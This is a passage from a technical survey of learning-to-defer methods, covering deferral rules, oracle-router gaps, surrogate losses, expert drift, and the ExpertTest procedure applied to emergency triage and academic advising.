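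The hospital needs no data on the private context U for this. The new column already reflects U's effect on the expert's answer and the outcome, averaged over the contexts that occur at x. The hospital can learn that physicians do well on a certain kind of patient without learning that this is because they ask about blood thinners.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use records of this kind and allow for an expert with side information that the model lacks. They prove that the most accurate deferral rule is to let the model give the most likely label, and to hand the case to the expert when

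P(M = Y | x) > max P(y | x)

If the model and the expert are equally accurate at x, either choice will do. The proof is short. For a fixed x, a rule can only predict one of the labels or defer. Each option has a fixed chance of being right, and the best rule takes the one most likely to be right. Its accuracy at x is therefore the larger of the model's and the expert's. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that, by the same argument, the best rule with several experts uses either the model or the most accurate expert at x, whichever is better.

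Deferral can be more accurate overall than both the model alone and the expert alone only if each is more accurate than the other on some inputs. Suppose half of all cases have input x, where the model's accuracy is 0.6 and the expert's is 0.8, and the other half have an input where the model's accuracy is 0.95 and the expert's is 0.9. The model alone gets 77.5% of cases right and the expert alone gets 85%. The best deferral rule sends only the cases at x to the expert and gets 87.5% right.

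If the hospital has a model it can't retrain, the rule should use that model's actual accuracy at x, not an ideal model's. Soen and colleagues state the rule in terms of expected loss, so that a missed bleed can count for more than an unnecessary admission. If asking the expert takes time or money, the rule should defer only when the expected improvement is worth more than the time or money spent. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the error added by choosing the wrong source at x is proportional to the difference between the two sources' error rates there. An estimate is most likely to pick the wrong source where those rates are nearly equal, so its most likely mistakes add little error.

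The records must show whether the expert and the model were each right, not just which of them should have answered. One way to record only the latter is to label each past case "defer" if the expert was right and the model wrong, and "don't defer" otherwise. In the example, only 35 of 100 cases would be labeled "defer", so a system that learned to predict the more common label would never defer at x, although deferring raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. The other 65 cases include 15 in which only the model was right and 50 in which the choice made no difference. With another expert, the 65 might include 45 in which only the model was right. The labels would be the same, but her accuracy would be 50%, so deferring would be a mistake. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that no fixed way of assigning such labels avoids this problem.

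### What linked records leave open

Linked records measure the expert's accuracy, but not how accurate she could be with the same context. Take the expert from the previous section, who misreads the context one time in five and is right in 68% of the cases at x. The outcome is positive 78% of the time when she answers "positive" and 42% of the time when she answers "negative". Another expert might read her context without error but have a weaker context, one that puts the probability of a positive outcome at 0.78 for half of the patients and 0.42 for the rest. The two experts would leave identical records, although practice could raise the first expert's accuracy to 80% and would not improve the second's. The hospital can conclude only that the value of context at x is at least 0.08, which the expert's answers already provide, and at most the ceiling of 0.4.

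A second limit, more important for deferral, is that the features identify a group of cases in which the expert is right more often than the model, but not which cases in that group she gets right. Of every 100 patients at x, the model and the expert with a perfect reading of the context disagree on 50. She is right on 35 of these and the model on 15. All 50 have the same features, so any rule based on features must treat them alike. The best it can do is defer to her on all 50, accepting her 15 mistakes to get her 35 right answers.

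Combining the features with the expert's answer is no more accurate here than her answer alone. When she says "positive", the outcome is positive 90% of the time, and when she says "negative", it is negative 70% of the time. Her answer is already the best prediction in both cases, so the best rule that uses both the features and her answer also scores 80%. Someone who saw the context directly could not do better either, because the remaining errors are due to chance.

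### Why oracle figures overstate the attainable gain

Studies of deferral and routing often report how an oracle router would do. This imaginary rule picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. At x it would score 95%, because the model and the expert are both wrong about only 5 patients in 100. The best usable rule scores 80%. The difference between the two gains over the model is easy to write down:

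- oracle's gain = P(expert right, model wrong)
- gain from deferring at x = P(expert right, model wrong) − P(expert wrong, model right)

In the example, these are 0.35 and 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. The oracle uses the expert's answer whenever she is right and the model is wrong, and never when the reverse is true, which requires knowing the outcome.

The oracle router's score can be very misleading. If the expert at x tosses a coin, the oracle router still scores 80%, although her answers are worthless and the best usable rule stays at the model's 60%. The problem gets worse with more sources. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) reports five simple classifiers on an artificial two-class problem. The best was right 53.5% of the time and the others about half of the time, but the oracle scored 99.5%. Five independent coins would give an oracle score of about 97%,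 so the 99.5% is little evidence that anyone could choose well among the five classifiers.

The oracle's accuracy is an upper limit only for rules that choose between the expert's answer and the model's. A rule that combines the two answers can reject both and score higher. For example, the least accurate expert in the table is wrong so often that reversing her answers would score 90%, while the oracle would score 60%. Experts like her are presumably rare.

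Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish three gains: the oracle's, the best that any rule could get from a given signal (such as the features), and the one a trained rule actually gets. The best gain from the signal is between zero and the oracle's gain. It equals the oracle's only if the signal always identifies a correct source when there is one. A trained rule can gain less than the best possible rule for the signal, so its failure doesn't prove that the features are uninformative.

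They then measured this for language models, where the features are the text of a question and the system must choose a model before seeing any answers. With eight models and four benchmarks, the oracle was 9.7 to 30.7 points more accurate than the best single model. The best practical router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average.

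Most of the gap in this second study is not due to chance. When Lu and colleagues asked each language model every question ten times and judged it by the majority of its attempts, about 93% of the gap remained. Whether a model can answer a particular question therefore seems fairly stable, but routers fail to predict it from the question. A better router might recover some of the gap. With patients there are no second attempts, so nobody can tell how much of an oracle's lead is due to chance.

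Forecasts about people can show the same pattern. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) studies predictions of which students will drop out of online courses. In the main setting, the best single model was right 76.2% of the time and the oracle 82.5%, but every trained selector scored between 74% and 77%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which concerns models that may abstain, divides a similar gap into noise in the outcomes, limits of the model class, errors in ranking cases by how likely the model is to be right, and limited data. Only the noise can't be reduced, but an oracle figure doesn't separate it from the other three.

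Linked records allow a fairer upper limit if the features sort cases into a modest number of groups. In each group, either the expert or the model was right more often, and the limit is the sum of these larger counts over the groups. No deferral rule using those groups could get more cases right. Shihab and colleagues show how to put confidence intervals around this limit. The groups have to be large, because if each contained a single case, the larger count would be 1 whenever either the expert or the model was right, and the sum would equal the oracle's score.

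### Stable experts, representative cases and enough of them

The theory so far assumes that P(M = Y | x) is fixed and that we can estimate it from past cases. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, collect evidence that it often changes. In one study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of crowdsourced image labels, they found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

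If the expert at x misreads the context 10% of the time in the morning and 40% of the time in the afternoon, her accuracy falls from 74% to 56%. Her pooled accuracy is 65%, so a rule that ignores the time defers to her all day. A rule that switched to the model in the afternoon would score 67%. Mou and colleagues accordingly compare the model's accuracy with the expert's accuracy at that moment, which they estimate from her recent record. They tested this only with simulated experts. As their set-up suggests, a system in use gets data on the expert only from the cases it defers to her, so it won't detect that she has improved on the kinds of cases it has stopped deferring.

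The cases must also be representative, in their contexts as well as their features. Suppose the share of patients at x with the more favourable context rises to three quarters. The features are unchanged, but the expert's accuracy rises to 85% and the model's to 75%, so her advantage is halved. Missing outcomes can hide the advantage altogether. If the hospital learns the outcome only for patients whom the expert calls positive, an instance of the selective labels problem, she and the model both appear to be 90% accurate at x.

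Finally, there must be enough cases at or near x to detect the expert's advantage. The expert who reads the context perfectly has a 20-point advantage, which reaches twice its standard error after about 46 linked cases with the same features. The expert who misreads it a fifth of the time has an 8-point advantage, which takes about 310 such cases to reach that threshold. In the triage data, groups of patients with identical features averaged about four patients.

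With continuous features, such as exact blood pressure, no two cases may ever be the same. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that a confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no label at x, such as whether the expert was right, has a minimum length if it must be valid for every distribution of the data. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) finds that the intervals can shrink towards zero only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the number of cases, which is roughly when some cases begin to share the same features by coincidence. To get around this limit, an analyst has to assume that experts are about equally accurate on similar inputs, or settle for an average over a group that may include inputs where the model is better.

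## Learning when to hand an input to the expert

A developer who has linked records can train a deferral rule on them. A network fitted to all the cases estimates the expert's accuracy on an input x partly from her answers on neighbouring inputs.

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model abstain when it is unsure and charges a fixed penalty for each abstention. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the penalty with the loss of whoever decides the case instead, and called the result learning to defer. Their decision maker sees the features and also some extra data, the private context U. With s = 1 if the model passes the case on and s = 0 if it answers, the loss on one case is

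(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

Rejection learning is the special case that assumes the expert's loss is the same on every input, so it can hand over inputs that the expert finds even harder than the model does.

Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of real decisions, so they simulated the expert with a second network that received one extra feature. When predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the simulated expert was wrong 24% of the time and the model 29%. They then flipped 30% of the expert's answers on younger defendants, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The trained rule deferred more often on older defendants, and the best systems were more accurate than the expert or the model alone. A simpler rule, which deferred whenever the model's score fell between two thresholds, could not adapt in this way because it did not use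 the defendant's age.

The extra feature in this experiment was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which is part of the outcome. No judge could know that in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find where an expert is reliable, but not that real experts have context this useful.

### Deferral as an extra class

Ideally, training would minimise the share of cases in which the chosen source is wrong. But this share changes in jumps as the rule changes, so the usual gradient methods can't minimise it, and exact minimisation is computationally intractable even in simple settings. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the best deferral rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

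Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two labels. Their network has one output for each label and an additional output for "defer". A softmax function turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. For a case with outcome y and expert's answer m, the loss is

L = −log p(y) − 1[m = y] × log p(defer)

where p(y) is the share for the true label, p(defer) is the share for "defer", and 1[m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. A case that the expert got right therefore counts as an example of two classes at once, its true label and "defer". A case that she got wrong counts only as an example of its label. In use, the system follows the largest output.

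To see that this gives the best rule, take all cases with features x and write a for the expert's accuracy there. The average loss is

−Σ P(y|x) log p(y) − a × log p(defer)

where the sum runs over the labels. The label probabilities add up to 1, so all the weights in this expression add up to 1 + a. An expression of this form is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight:

p(y) = P(y|x) / (1 + a) and p(defer) = a / (1 + a)

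Because the denominators are the same, "defer" is the largest output exactly when a exceeds the probability of the most likely label.

At the input where 60% of outcomes are positive and the expert is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.33 for "positive", 0.22 for "negative" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If the expert is right only 50% of the time, the shares are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the system answers "positive".

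Consistency can matter in practice. Mozannar and Sontag also extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to several labels and proved that the extended loss is not consistent. They tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the others. The system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss fell towards zero during training while the expert's stayed constant, which made keeping every case seem best.

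### Estimates of expert accuracy above 1

A hospital may want the expert's estimated accuracy as well as the decision to defer, for instance to judge whether the expected improvement is worth a physician's time. Rearranging the formula for p(defer) gives

estimated accuracy = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

This estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeds 1 whenever p(defer) is above one half. At p(defer) = 0.55, for example, it is 122%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) illustrates the problem with an expert who is always right and two labels that are equally likely. The correct shares are then 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferring, so p(defer) should not go above one half even for a perfect expert. But the softmax allows it to rise to almost 1, and neural networks are often overconfident.

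Verma and Nalisnick trained such a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the expert's probability of being right was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even with these estimates capped at 1, the expert's estimated and actual accuracy differed by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

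Their repair, one-versus-all training, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each label ("Is it this label?") and one for the expert ("Is she right?"). If g is the network's output for the expert question, her estimated accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Training raises g on cases the expert got right and lowers it on cases she got wrong. This amounts to a logistic regression on the column of 1s and 0s that an analyst can add to linked records. The system still follows the largest output, and the loss is still consistent. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, but the estimated probabilities of the labels no longer have to add up to 1.

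*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the fault to the original loss's treatment of "defer" as just another label, rather than to the softmax. The label probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate number. The paper proved that any loss of this family with the same symmetry between "defer" and the labels permits accuracy estimates above 1. Its alternative keeps a softmax for the labels and estimates the expert's accuracy separately, which gives valid values for both.

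### Training together or afterwards

A simpler method is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to estimate the probability that the expert is right, and defer when that probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this also leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training both parts together because a limited classifier can then concentrate on the cases it won't defer. For example, suppose a linear classifier can't separate the labels in two groups of patients at once. If the expert is always right about one group, the classifier should be fitted to the other.

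Their simulations of this situation only partly support the argument. Joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average than separate training, but only when they trained the classifier to ignore every case the expert got right. That change makes the loss inconsistent. With the consistent loss, the two methods did about equally well.

Joint training helped more when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set, the average advantage over a range of simulated experts was about one point, and on a set of tweets labelled for hate speech the advantage was half a point or less. A hospital with a large, well-trained model therefore has little reason to expect much from retraining it jointly with a deferral rule, which may also be very expensive.

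Soen and colleagues work with a finished model and train only the rule. They imagine reweighting the population to favour the model, so that inputs on which it has a low expected loss become more common, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the real population. They do the same for the expert. The system defers where the ratio of the model's reweighted population to the expert's is low. For one standard choice of penalty, and leaving out a constant that is the same for all inputs, the ratio at x is

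exp((expert's expected loss − model's expected loss) / γ)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Let γ be 0.5 and count each error as a loss of 1. Where the model is right 60% of the time and the expert 80%, the ratio is 0.67. Where the model is right 95% of the time and the expert 90%, it is 1.11. A threshold of 1 reproduces the best rule, and a hospital that is short of physicians can lower the threshold without retraining anything.

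The version that Soen and colleagues recommend in practice gives more weight to outcomes that the expert predicts well, and it can defer on different inputs than the best rule would. In their experiments, it was competitive with common methods and held up better when they corrupted the data in various ways. Their theory treats the expert as a function of the same features as the model, so it leaves out the expert's private context.

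### Several experts, and experts whose skill changes

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the softmax and one-versus-all losses by giving each expert a "defer" output. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that adding experts can make the system less accurate, even though it could in principle ignore them.

Researchers trained a small image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and gradually added simulated "dog experts". Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds, 75% on other dogs, and no better than chance on everything else. As the number of experts grew, both the classifier and the system as a whole became less accurate.

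This happens because, with several experts, the denominator in the formula for the best shares becomes 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. At the input with 60% positive outcomes, one expert with 80% accuracy leaves a gap of 0.11 between the shares for "positive" and "negative". Ten such experts leave a gap of only 0.02, which makes it much harder for the classifier to learn which label is more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest counting at most one expert for each training case, the one with the highest current "defer" output among those who got the case right. They prove that the new loss is consistent, and it reduced the problem in their experiments.

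Even a single expert's accuracy may change over time. Mou and colleagues account for this with a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives the features of the current case and whether the expert was right on the last case for which the system has feedback. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. Compared with a rule that ignored time, the network raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. When they replayed each annotator's 200 actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

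Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist who tires over the working week, exaggerating the drift to make differences between the methods easier to see. The system's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.792 to 0.836 on average across 14 chest X-ray findings. On tweets, with an expert whose accuracy declined steadily, the system's accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.1%.

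Most of the benefit came from learning the typical pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the annotators reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, and a simpler system with a separate "defer" output for each position in the session did about as well as the recurrent network. A hospital where fatigue follows a regular schedule might therefore get much of the gain by adding the hour of the shift to the features. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped in a way that was absent from the training data.

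### How many cases it takes to detect an advantage

A trained rule can borrow information from similar inputs, but checking it on a particular group of patients still takes enough new cases from that group. The most efficient check has the expert and the model answer the same cases. Score a case +1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both or neither are right. The average score is the expert's advantage, δ. If exactly one source is right on a share d of the cases, the variance of the score is d − δ². To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases must be about

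n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose exactly one source is right on 20% of cases, with the expert alone right on 12.5% and the model alone on 7.5%. The expert's advantage is 5 points, and the required sample size n is 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 cases. Only about 124 of these distinguish the two sources, with roughly 78 favoring the expert and 46 favoring the model. If the expert and the model were instead tested on separate groups of patients, with accuracies of 80% and 75%, the comparison would take about 1,090 patients per group.

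The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the advantage. Detecting an advantage of 2.5 points would take about 2,500 paired cases, four times as many. Detecting the 20-point advantage of the expert who reads the context perfectly would take only about 90. With 46 cases, that advantage would be twice its standard error, but there would be only about an even chance of detecting it.

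The triage data cover 3,617 patients, enough for only five groups of 620. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a hospital tested 20 groups in which the expert and the model were equally accurate, on average one would show a difference by chance. Using a stricter significance level of 0.25% for each group would compensate for this but raise the requirement to about 1,180 cases per group.

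### What is lost by choosing one source

At the input with 60% positive outcomes, the expert's answer alone was as good as any combination of her answer with the features. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite extreme. Two yes-or-no features determine which of four equally likely labels is correct. The model has only the first feature, such as a summary of vital signs, and the expert has only the second, such as something the patient told her.

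| Model's feature | Expert's feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | C |
| 1 | 1 | D |

If the model's feature is 0, the label is A or B with equal probability, so the model is right half the time. If the expert's feature is 0, the label is A or C, and the expert is also right half the time. If each guesses at random between the two remaining labels, these accuracies are the same whatever the other's feature is. A deferral rule that uses the model's feature is therefore right half the time, whichever of the two it chooses, while a predictor that uses both features is always right.

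The expert doesn't have to report her feature. She answers A or C when it is 0, and B or D when it is 1, so her answer reveals it. Combining her answer with the model's feature therefore also gives the right answer every time, although her answer alone is wrong half the time. Deferring a case to the expert discards the model's information about it.

Pugnana and colleagues propose a method called Learning to Ask. One predictor uses only the features, and an enriched predictor also uses whatever the expert provides, such as a label, a degree of confidence or an additional finding. A selector uses the features to decide whether to ask the expert. With no limit on questions, it should ask whenever the expert's input lowers the expected loss. If a hospital can ask about only 10% of patients, the selector should choose those for whom the expected reduction is largest. Deferral is the special case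 in which the enriched predictor repeats the expert's answer.

They tested this on an artificial four-label task in which the expert and the model had two features each. When the system queried the expert on more than half of the cases, it was much more accurate than deferral. But training the enriched predictor before the other parts did worse than deferral when the system queried the expert on 30% of cases or fewer, because the enriched predictor was so good that the rest of the system relied on it too much. Training all the parts together avoided this.

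They then used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions. When the expert provided only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, Learning to Ask did no better than deferral. When the expert provided the share of physicians who had reported each condition, its accuracy was up to about 5 points higher than deferral's. The system was more accurate than both the expert and the model only when it asked about at least 95% of cases. The comparison also favours the richer input, because the shares pool several physicians' opinions, while the verdict simulates one physician's reading. The test is weak evidence about private context, since the physicians and the model worked from the same images.

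The system can also give information to the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as a set of retrieved documents. The same advice may correct one expert's mistakes and add nothing for another. For each expert, the best rule finds the advice option, which may be no advice, with the lowest combined penalty for errors and fees. It then chooses the expert with the lowest total.

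A natural surrogate that multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice, but one version of the surrogate scores the first expert at 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second at 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40, so it picks the second, which has the lower score. The 0.90 loss raises the first expert's score even though the system would never use that option.

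### When the human decides what to delegate

In many settings, the human decides whether to hand a case to the machine. She can use her private context to make that choice, which a deferral rule cannot do. But she lacks some of the machine's information, so she has to treat cases alike when they look the same to her. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, call a group of cases that look the same to the human a human category. In their model, the human knows how well she and the machine each do on average in every category, and she delegates the categories in which the machine does better.

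They ask how a designer should build the machine, given that people will use it in this way. The machine that is most accurate on its own may be a poor choice. Suppose a machine helps a traveller book flights, half for personal trips and half for business. On personal trips, she should pay $10 more than the usual fare when prices are rising and $10 less when they are falling. On business trips, she should always pay the usual fare. She knows the type of trip but not whether prices are rising or falling. The machine receives only the price trend as input.

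If the machine has to handle every trip, it minimises its average squared error by going $5 above or below the usual fare, which gives an error of 25 on both types of trip. The traveller then delegates her personal trips, where her own error would be 100, and books business trips herself without error. The team's average error is 12.5. A machine that always goes the full $10 above or below would have an average error of 50 on its own, but it makes no error on the personal trips she delegates, so the team's average error is zero. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can be better than the best standalone machine by an arbitrarily large factor.

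Finding the best delegate means choosing the categories in which the machine should do well, which is computationally intractable in general. Efficient methods exist for some cases, such as when either the human or the machine observes only a few features. A designer can also release a machine, see where people use it, retrain it on those cases, and repeat. In the flight example, one round of retraining is enough to find the best delegate. In simulations by Greenwood and colleagues, this process did not always find the best delegate, but the result often performed quite well.

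The model assumes that people delegate correctly. The clinical studies described earlier give some reason to doubt this. Greenwood and colleagues show how to extend their model to people who distrust algorithms or prefer to stay in control, so that a designer can account for these habits.

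## Statistical tests of whether experts use information the features lack

A hospital considering automating a decision needs to know whether its physicians' answers contain information that a model could not get from the features. Comparing accuracy can't show this, because a physician who has such information can still be less accurate than the model. Alur and colleagues therefore developed ExpertTest, a statistical test that uses only the features X, the expert's answer M and the outcome Y for each case, and doesn't require training a model.

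### How ExpertTest works

The null hypothesis is that Y and M are independent given X. In the triage example, this means that among patients with the same features, those whom the physicians admit do badly exactly as often as those they send home. If the hypothesis is false, the physicians' answers carry information about the outcome that no function of X contains. The test has four steps:

1. Find the two cases with the most similar features, set them aside as a pair, and repeat until there are L pairs.
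2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, for example the number of mistakes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the expert's two answers and leave the features and outcomes where they are. This produces one artificial dataset. Repeat the whole step to get K of them.
4. Calculate τ, the share of artificial datasets with a lower loss than the real one, tossing a coin to decide each tie. Reject the null hypothesis if τ is no larger than a chosen level α, such as 0.05.

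If the null hypothesis is true and the two patients in a pair have identical features, the expert was equally likely to give her two answers in either order. The real dataset is then a random arrangement like the swapped ones, and its loss is no more likely than theirs to be among the lowest. If she knows something beyond X, swapping tends to attach her answers to the wrong patients, which raises the loss.

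With yes-or-no answers and outcomes, most pairs don't affect the test, because a swap changes nothing if the physician gave both patients the same answer or if both had the same outcome. The informative pairs are those in which she admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. In such a pair she is either right about both patients or wrong about both, and under the null hypothesis the two are equally likely. With ten informative pairs, the probability that she gets all ten right is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and the probability that she gets at least eight right is about 0.055.

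A swap in an informative pair either creates one missed bleed and one unnecessary admission or removes one of each, so the result is the same however the hospital weighs the two mistakes. A physician's general caution doesn't count against her, since swapping leaves the number of admissions unchanged.

### How imperfect matches cause false rejections

Alur and colleagues prove that when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of rejecting it is at most

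α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

The last term is small if there are many artificial datasets. The middle term accounts for imperfect matches. Each pair has a true probability that the expert would have given her two answers in the opposite order, and ε is the largest gap between that probability and one half across all pairs. If every pair matches exactly, ε is zero.

Suppose a physician admits 60% of patients with one set of features and 50% of patients with a slightly different set. If she admits only one patient from such a pair, the probability that it is the first is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6, so ε is at least 0.1. If the first patient is also more likely to do badly, the physician will tend to look right even if she knows nothing beyond X. In the extreme case, where the first patient is always the one who does badly, her probability of getting ten informative pairs out of ten right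 would be 0.6%, six times the probability the test assumes.

With α at 0.05, 100 pairs and 1,000 artificial datasets, the bound on the false rejection rate is 0.051 for exact matches. It rises to 0.15 if ε is 0.001 and to 0.69 if ε is 0.01. These are upper limits, but the actual rate can also be high. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues drew 500 cases with three continuous features and gave the expert no private context. The share of false rejections rose sharply with the number of pairs, and when they paired every case, the test rejected the true hypothesis every time.

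Using fewer pairs keeps the matches close but makes real expertise harder to detect. In another simulation, all the pairs matched exactly and were informative, and the expert got 70% of them right. The test detected her expertise about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40.

More data also brings closer matches, but slowly when there are many features. In the proof, the distance between paired cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of continuous features. With nine such features, halving the distance takes 512 times as many cases. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure scales poorly with the number of features and suggest that other tests of conditional independence would work better when there are many.

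### An expert who predicts worse than the model

The test can find information in poor predictions, as the earlier example shows. In that example, Y = X + U + noise, and the expert answers with sign(X) + sign(U) plus her own noise. Alur and colleagues drew X uniformly from −2 to 2 and U uniformly from −1 to 1, with a variance of 1 for both noise terms. The model's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. The best linear rescaling of her answers reduced her error only to 1.92.

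They then generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases each and ran the test with 100 pairs matched on X. It rejected the null hypothesis in 94% of the datasets. When they also matched on U, so that the expert had no information beyond the matched features, it rejected in only 3%. Her answers are useful in this example despite their large errors, because the best combination of X and her answer has a mean squared error of about 1.20, lower than the model can reach alone.

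### The study of emergency admissions

Alur and colleagues applied the test to the 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding described at the start. They had selected these patients by searching hospital records for signs of bleeding and checking the charts by hand. They left out patients whose symptoms had another cause, such as a nosebleed, or whose records lacked an input to the Glasgow-Blatchford score. X was the score's nine inputs, with the laboratory values and vital signs grouped into the score's bands. M was again the decision to admit or discharge, and Y was the adverse outcome defined earlier, which about 42% of patients had.

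All the pairs matched exactly except 265 of the 1,808 in the last row. With 1,000 artificial datasets, the results were:

| Pairs | Informative pairs | Physicians right about both patients | Physicians wrong about both patients | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

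The test with 1,000 pairs gives the cleanest evidence because all its pairs match exactly. Only 44 of them are informative, largely because physicians admitted most patients, but the physicians were right in 42 of those 44. If each had been a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about once in 18 billion attempts. The test with 100 pairs misses the 5% level only because it has six informative pairs.

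The physicians saw the exact laboratory results, while the score puts them into bands, so they might have done better than the nine inputs allow without learning anything at the bedside. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with exact values for the two blood tests, blood pressure and pulse. With 1,000 pairs, the physicians were right in 36 informative pairs and wrong in 6. No two patients matched exactly, but the differences within pairs were very small at this number of pairs, so banding is unlikely to explain the result. The rest of the hospital record could still explain some of it. For example, a list of current medicines is not among the nine inputs, but a larger model could use it.

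The rejection applies to the patients as a whole. With hundreds of combinations of features, the 44 informative pairs are too few to show which patients benefit from a physician's judgment. Finding those groups takes a different method. The rejection also doesn't imply that the physicians are more accurate for any group of patients. The decisions that passed the test were right far less often than the rule that admits everyone with a score above 7.

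The practical gain may also be small. In their later paper on these patients, Alur and colleagues used the features to divide patients into seven groups and predicted the average outcome in each. Adding the physicians' decisions lowered the mean squared error on 724 new patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362. They did not consider this improvement significant because the confidence intervals overlapped. But both errors were measured on the same patients, so comparing them patient by patient would have been a more sensitive test.

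### When the decision can change the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's answer does not affect the outcome. If it does, M and Y can be related even though the expert knows nothing beyond X. In the triage study, specialists usually decided on urgent procedures, which reduces this problem. But Alur and colleagues could see a discharged patient's return only if it was to the same hospital system. A patient who went home, bled again and sought help elsewhere would count as a correct discharge. Some admitted patients may also have had a procedure but would have been fine at home without it, and they would count as correct admissions.

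Both gaps favour the physicians. Among the 1,000 exact pairs, the 42 to 2 split suggests that the odds of a recorded adverse outcome were about 21 times as high for an admitted patient as for a matched patient who went home. This ratio is imprecise because the physicians were wrong in only two pairs. Still, the gaps would have to distort the records a great deal to explain all of this difference in odds.

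The problem is more serious where the expert's job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to academic advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flags students at risk. It replaces the expert's answer with an action, such as recommending a timetable. An adviser who gave helpful advice to students at random would produce a relationship between action and outcome without using any private context. The same could happen if students asked for help with next term's timetable because they already intended to return. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of features, actions and outcomes alone can never show that an adviser used private context to choose actions that helped.

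Their data covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 types of action. They tested each type for both positive and negative relationships with outcomes, because an adviser who recognises a struggling student may act most often for students who then do badly. After correcting for the number of tests, five types were significantly related to results in the same term. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a timetable was associated with staying enrolled. Correcting a timetable, discussing problems with progress and asking a student to make an appointment were each associated with lower grades. None of the actions taken in the first year was significantly related to outcomes after four years.

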